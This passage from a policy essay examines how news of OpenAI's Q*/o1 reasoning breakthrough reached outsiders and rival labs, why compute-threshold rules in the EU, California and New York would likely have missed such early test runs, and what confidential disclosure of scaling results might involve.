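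Employees are poorly placed to recognise an important result if they lack clearance for the project, have seen only a demonstration or a single best score, or left the company before the larger runs. Seniority doesn't always help. Chen thinks that researchers can become fixed on their own idea of how good results come about, and that younger researchers often have fewer set expectations.

Several insiders who agree may not provide much more evidence than one. Tworek puts it more strongly: "You have 100 researchers that think the same thing. You essentially have one researcher." Chen says OpenAI's researchers give a lot of weight to the enthusiasm of managers whose past work they respect. If ten people are excited because the same manager is, an outsider who hears from all of them has learned about one person's judgement.

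Even researchers with excellent access can disagree about what the evidence means. Tworek and Pachocki both saw reasoning models develop from small experiments into products, but they disagree about whether continual learning needs a new paradigm. Tworek thinks today's reasoning models get stuck because they can't update what they know after a failure, and that more of the same training may not fix this. Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the goal, but says language models have been able to learn from material in their prompts since GPT-3 and that RL makes them better at it. He thinks OpenAI is already working on the problem by scaling its existing methods.

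## Whether the warning reaches anyone outside the lab

The fifth premise of the argument for early warning is that outsiders lack the information insiders get from test runs. For reasoning models, this was only partly true. The press reported on OpenAI's project within about two months of the result that convinced Brown, and nearly ten months before o1-preview came out. But the reports left out most of what a forecaster would have needed.

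### What leaked about Q\*

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), a Reuters report of 22 November 2023, said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had two unnamed sources and never saw the letter. One source said that a new model from a project called Q\*, given "vast computing resources", could solve certain maths problems. The model was only at grade-school level, but its results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify what the model could do.

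Altman had given a public hint a week earlier. He told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed the frontier of discovery forward, most recently "in the last couple weeks". He did not say what he had seen.

Many readers encountered the story as a possible explanation for the board's decision to fire Altman. Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune the next day that the breakthrough may have contributed to the decision. The story's one technical detail was also unimpressive, because GPT-4 could already solve most grade-school maths problems.

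### What outsiders worked out within days

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, published a detailed guess about Q\* two days after the Reuters story, in *The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023). He started from the name, which suggested Q-values (estimates in RL of how good an action is) and A\*, a classic search algorithm. He then looked for published techniques that would let a language model search. In one, tree of thoughts, the model branches into several possible next steps. In another, a process reward model scores each step instead of the whole answer. Lambert guessed that OpenAI was using these scores to train the model with RL, and was using the "vast computing resources" to have AI do the scoring instead of people.

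The journalist Timothy Lee reached a similar conclusion after a few days of reading. In Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, he guessed that OpenAI was working toward a language model combined with the kind of search AlphaGo used, ideally trained with RL. One clue was that OpenAI had hired Brown that year. Brown had announced in June that he would try to make the methods behind his game-playing programs "truly general", and thought the benefits could be huge even if answers became 1,000 times slower and more costly.

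So a careful reader could have known by early December 2023 that OpenAI was probably using RL to improve step-by-step reasoning, starting with maths, and might let models think for much longer. That was much of what was new about o1.

The guesses were less accurate about how the method would work. Lee gave GPT-4 a puzzle about seating 15 wedding guests, and it got stuck at the fourth table. He noted that it could backtrack by writing more text, but thought this wouldn't scale well and that tree search would work better. By then, OpenAI's researchers had probably seen a model backtrack that way. DeepSeek's R1 later worked without tree search or step-by-step scores.

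Outsiders also couldn't find out whether the method worked beyond maths or how quickly its scores rose with compute. Lambert thought the method was a much smaller leap than people believed, and said it was unclear how far training on AI-generated data could scale. Lee doubted that Q\* was the crucial breakthrough towards AGI. Both views were reasonable, since one promising result from a lab with hundreds of projects is weak evidence of a new paradigm.

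### Why rivals waited for the release

Other frontier labs had heard the same news and employed people well qualified to interpret it. According to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they did not catch up until o1 came out. Greenblatt heard this from someone he considers credible but does not name.

In this account, other leading companies were well behind OpenAI on RL and reasoning, but OpenAI's staff believed they had already made similar progress. OpenAI had had the improvements for some time, and releasing o1 helped its rivals far more than OpenAI expected. Greenblatt thinks the rivals had little motive to copy the work earlier because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. He concludes that secrecy worked surprisingly well despite all the press coverage, and that employees of one AI company may be very bad at judging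 where the others stand.

Brown's story of the researcher whose new colleagues changed their research agenda after o1 came out supports this, but less than it seems to, because Greenblatt's source may also have been at OpenAI.

The release dates also fit the quick spread that McGrew described. In the 295 days between the Reuters story and o1-preview, no rival released a comparable reasoning model. After o1-preview, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking within 98 days, DeepSeek released R1 within 130 (on 20 January 2025), and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet within 165.

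Some of the rivals had probably started before o1. DeepSeek had published its GRPO algorithm in February 2024, and it previewed its reasoning model only 69 days after o1-preview, which would be very fast for a team starting from nothing. The main effect of o1's release on these companies may therefore have been to change how much they invested in reasoning, rather than to give them the idea.

OpenAI released a model that anyone could try on their own problems and two charts showing that scores kept rising with more compute, but it did not publish its training recipe. The model and charts largely answered the two questions that the leak had left open, about generality and scaling. A lab can therefore keep its recipe secret and still give rivals the information that matters most to them.

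The gap between insiders and the public has probably grown since. McGrew told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that people outside the frontier labs were probably no longer seeing new refinements in reasoning, and that he used to read academic papers that rediscovered things OpenAI had found long before. Knowledge does move between labs when people change jobs. McGrew says OpenAI was working on models that can use a computer before Anthropic's founders left. One member of that project went to Anthropic, which later released such a feature, and another stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator. Friends asked McGrew whether he had seen Anthropic's release coming, and he had expected it for several years.

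### Why compute thresholds miss small runs

If outsiders can't infer the important facts, a government could require labs to report them. Most existing rules for frontier AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this made sense while progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Such runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see who was doing them. Scaling laws also let regulators predict roughly how strong the next model would be. Neither of these helps much when the improvement comes from a new method.

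The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the laws in California and New York set one of 10²⁶. A derisking run with a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation model uses 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold. Even Kimi K2's full pretraining run, at about 3 × 10²⁴, falls below both thresholds. A threshold low enough to catch most derisking runs would also cover SmolLM3 and many other models that don't matter to anyone preparing for a new paradigm.

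Whether an RL test counts under the two state laws depends on how much compute the starting model took, not on how new or promising the method is. Both laws add the compute for RL and other later training to the compute used for the original model. If a lab starts from a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, even a very short RL test produces a model above the threshold. If it starts from one that took 5 × 10²⁵ and adds 3.75% for RL, the same share as R1-Zero, the total is only about 5.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

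The labs themselves look at more than compute when deciding which models need detailed safety assessments. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, says that some developers let models below a compute threshold skip these assessments. But research and assessment teams also look for planned runs that might produce a big jump in ability, and a large compute multiplier is one sign they consider. Some developers are building dashboards that track such jumps during training. A regulator could use the same signs only if the lab shared them.

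### What the law requires before release

Several laws create duties that apply before a model's release or while a company uses it internally.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty before release or on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it |
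| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and company revenue above $500 million | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Send similar summaries, and file a statement of the company's owners and contacts |

The EU notification can come early, since a lab usually knows how large a planned run will be. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market. The report includes a general description of the training method and how it differs from that of the company's earlier models. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring a description of a new method, but it concerns a model that is nearly ready for release. The AI Act also exempts research and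 testing before a model reaches the market, so a derisking run by itself creates no duty to report.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to third parties. For models still in internal use, the company sends a quarterly summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The public might have learned more under an earlier draft. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a provision in the August version called "Internal use assessment publication".

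New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement consists mostly of names and addresses, but it must also contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the law, which could perhaps let the office ask about new training methods. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Like the New York and California laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

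Probably none of these rules would have brought OpenAI's reasoning results to a government's notice in late 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so a small RL test on it would have fallen well short of the state threshold. The test would have exceeded the EU's threshold, but OpenAI was not yet putting the test model on the market. Even a larger model would have made little difference in California, where the duty concerns catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that a prototype for solving maths problems posed no such risk, without mentioning that the method behind it was about to change the field.

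Employees can sometimes raise the alarm themselves. The researchers in the Reuters story reportedly wrote to OpenAI's board. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who runs training experiments might not qualify, and a promising scaling curve isn't in itself a catastrophic risk.

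### Proposals for wider disclosure

Several US proposals from autumn 2026 would give the federal government more information about AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials would see part of the research process, but not necessarily the results of test runs. In September, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

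A separate Senate draft would go further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end the quarterly summaries in California and New York unless Congress replaced them.

Caputo comes closer to the problem of derisking runs by recommending that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation as well as data and computing power. He does not propose reports on individual test results. The following example sketches what a useful report would contain, using invented numbers.

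| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| General kind of method | RL on tasks whose answers a computer can check |
| Sizes tested | 1, 10 and 100 units of compute; 1,000 planned |
| Results and fitted curve | Pass rates of 30%, 38% and 46%, or 8 points per tenfold increase |
| Lab's own forecast | 70% chance of reaching at least 52% in the planned run; release in about nine months |

A reader can use the sizes of the test runs to see how far the lab is extrapolating. An official could fit an S-shaped curve to the separate results instead of a straight line and see how much the forecast changes. The lab's own forecast matters most, because officials can later check it against what happened. A count of similar projects that failed would also help.

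The report also needs a trigger other than training compute. One option is the lab's decision to scale, for instance when it commits more than a set share of its research compute to a method it has not used in any released model. Such a decision leaves budget records that an auditor could check. In OpenAI's case, this trigger would have come later than the conclusive sign, but probably still months before o1-preview.

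### The case against disclosure

Companies would object that these reports contain trade secrets. A lab can leave out its recipe and describe only the general kind of method, but the case of o1 suggests that this wouldn't fully protect the lab. Rivals responded once they could see how well the method worked, and a curve that is useful to an official would be just as useful to them. The whole report would have to stay secret. SB 53 offers a model, since it limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Those staff could still leak the contents or later join a competitor, so a government would have to keep the group small.

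False alarms are another concern. Officials who received a report on each of OpenAI's 300 or so projects would soon stop reading them. Reporting only the methods that a lab has decided to scale would cut the number to perhaps a dozen a year, though some of those methods, like Arrakis, would still fail. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the government responds. If it prepares new safety tests or briefs the agencies that defend against cyberattacks, it loses some staff time. If it delays the training run, the company could lose a great deal.

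If officials could block models, labs might report less honestly. A lab that expects a strong forecast to bring restrictions has a reason to report late or to predict a smaller gain. Officials could check old forecasts against the finished models and penalise companies whose forecasts are consistently too low, but they would need several years of records and people who can interpret a scaling curve. The Frontier Model Forum describes the science of predicting capabilities as still "nascent", so an honest lab could also be wrong several times in a row.

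The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could speed up the competition it is meant to help governments prepare for. If a report about a new training method leaked, rivals might start work on it months earlier, and the public would have less time to prepare. Greenblatt's account is some evidence for this, because it describes rivals who held back only while they were unsure that the method mattered.

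But the same account suggests that secrecy can also make companies hurry. If OpenAI's staff wrongly believed that others had already caught up, they had less reason to hold o1 back. An official who received confidential reports from every lab would have known that OpenAI was well ahead. If the official had told OpenAI this, the company might have been more willing to wait, or it might have tried to extend its lead. Even a vague statement would have revealed something about its competitors.
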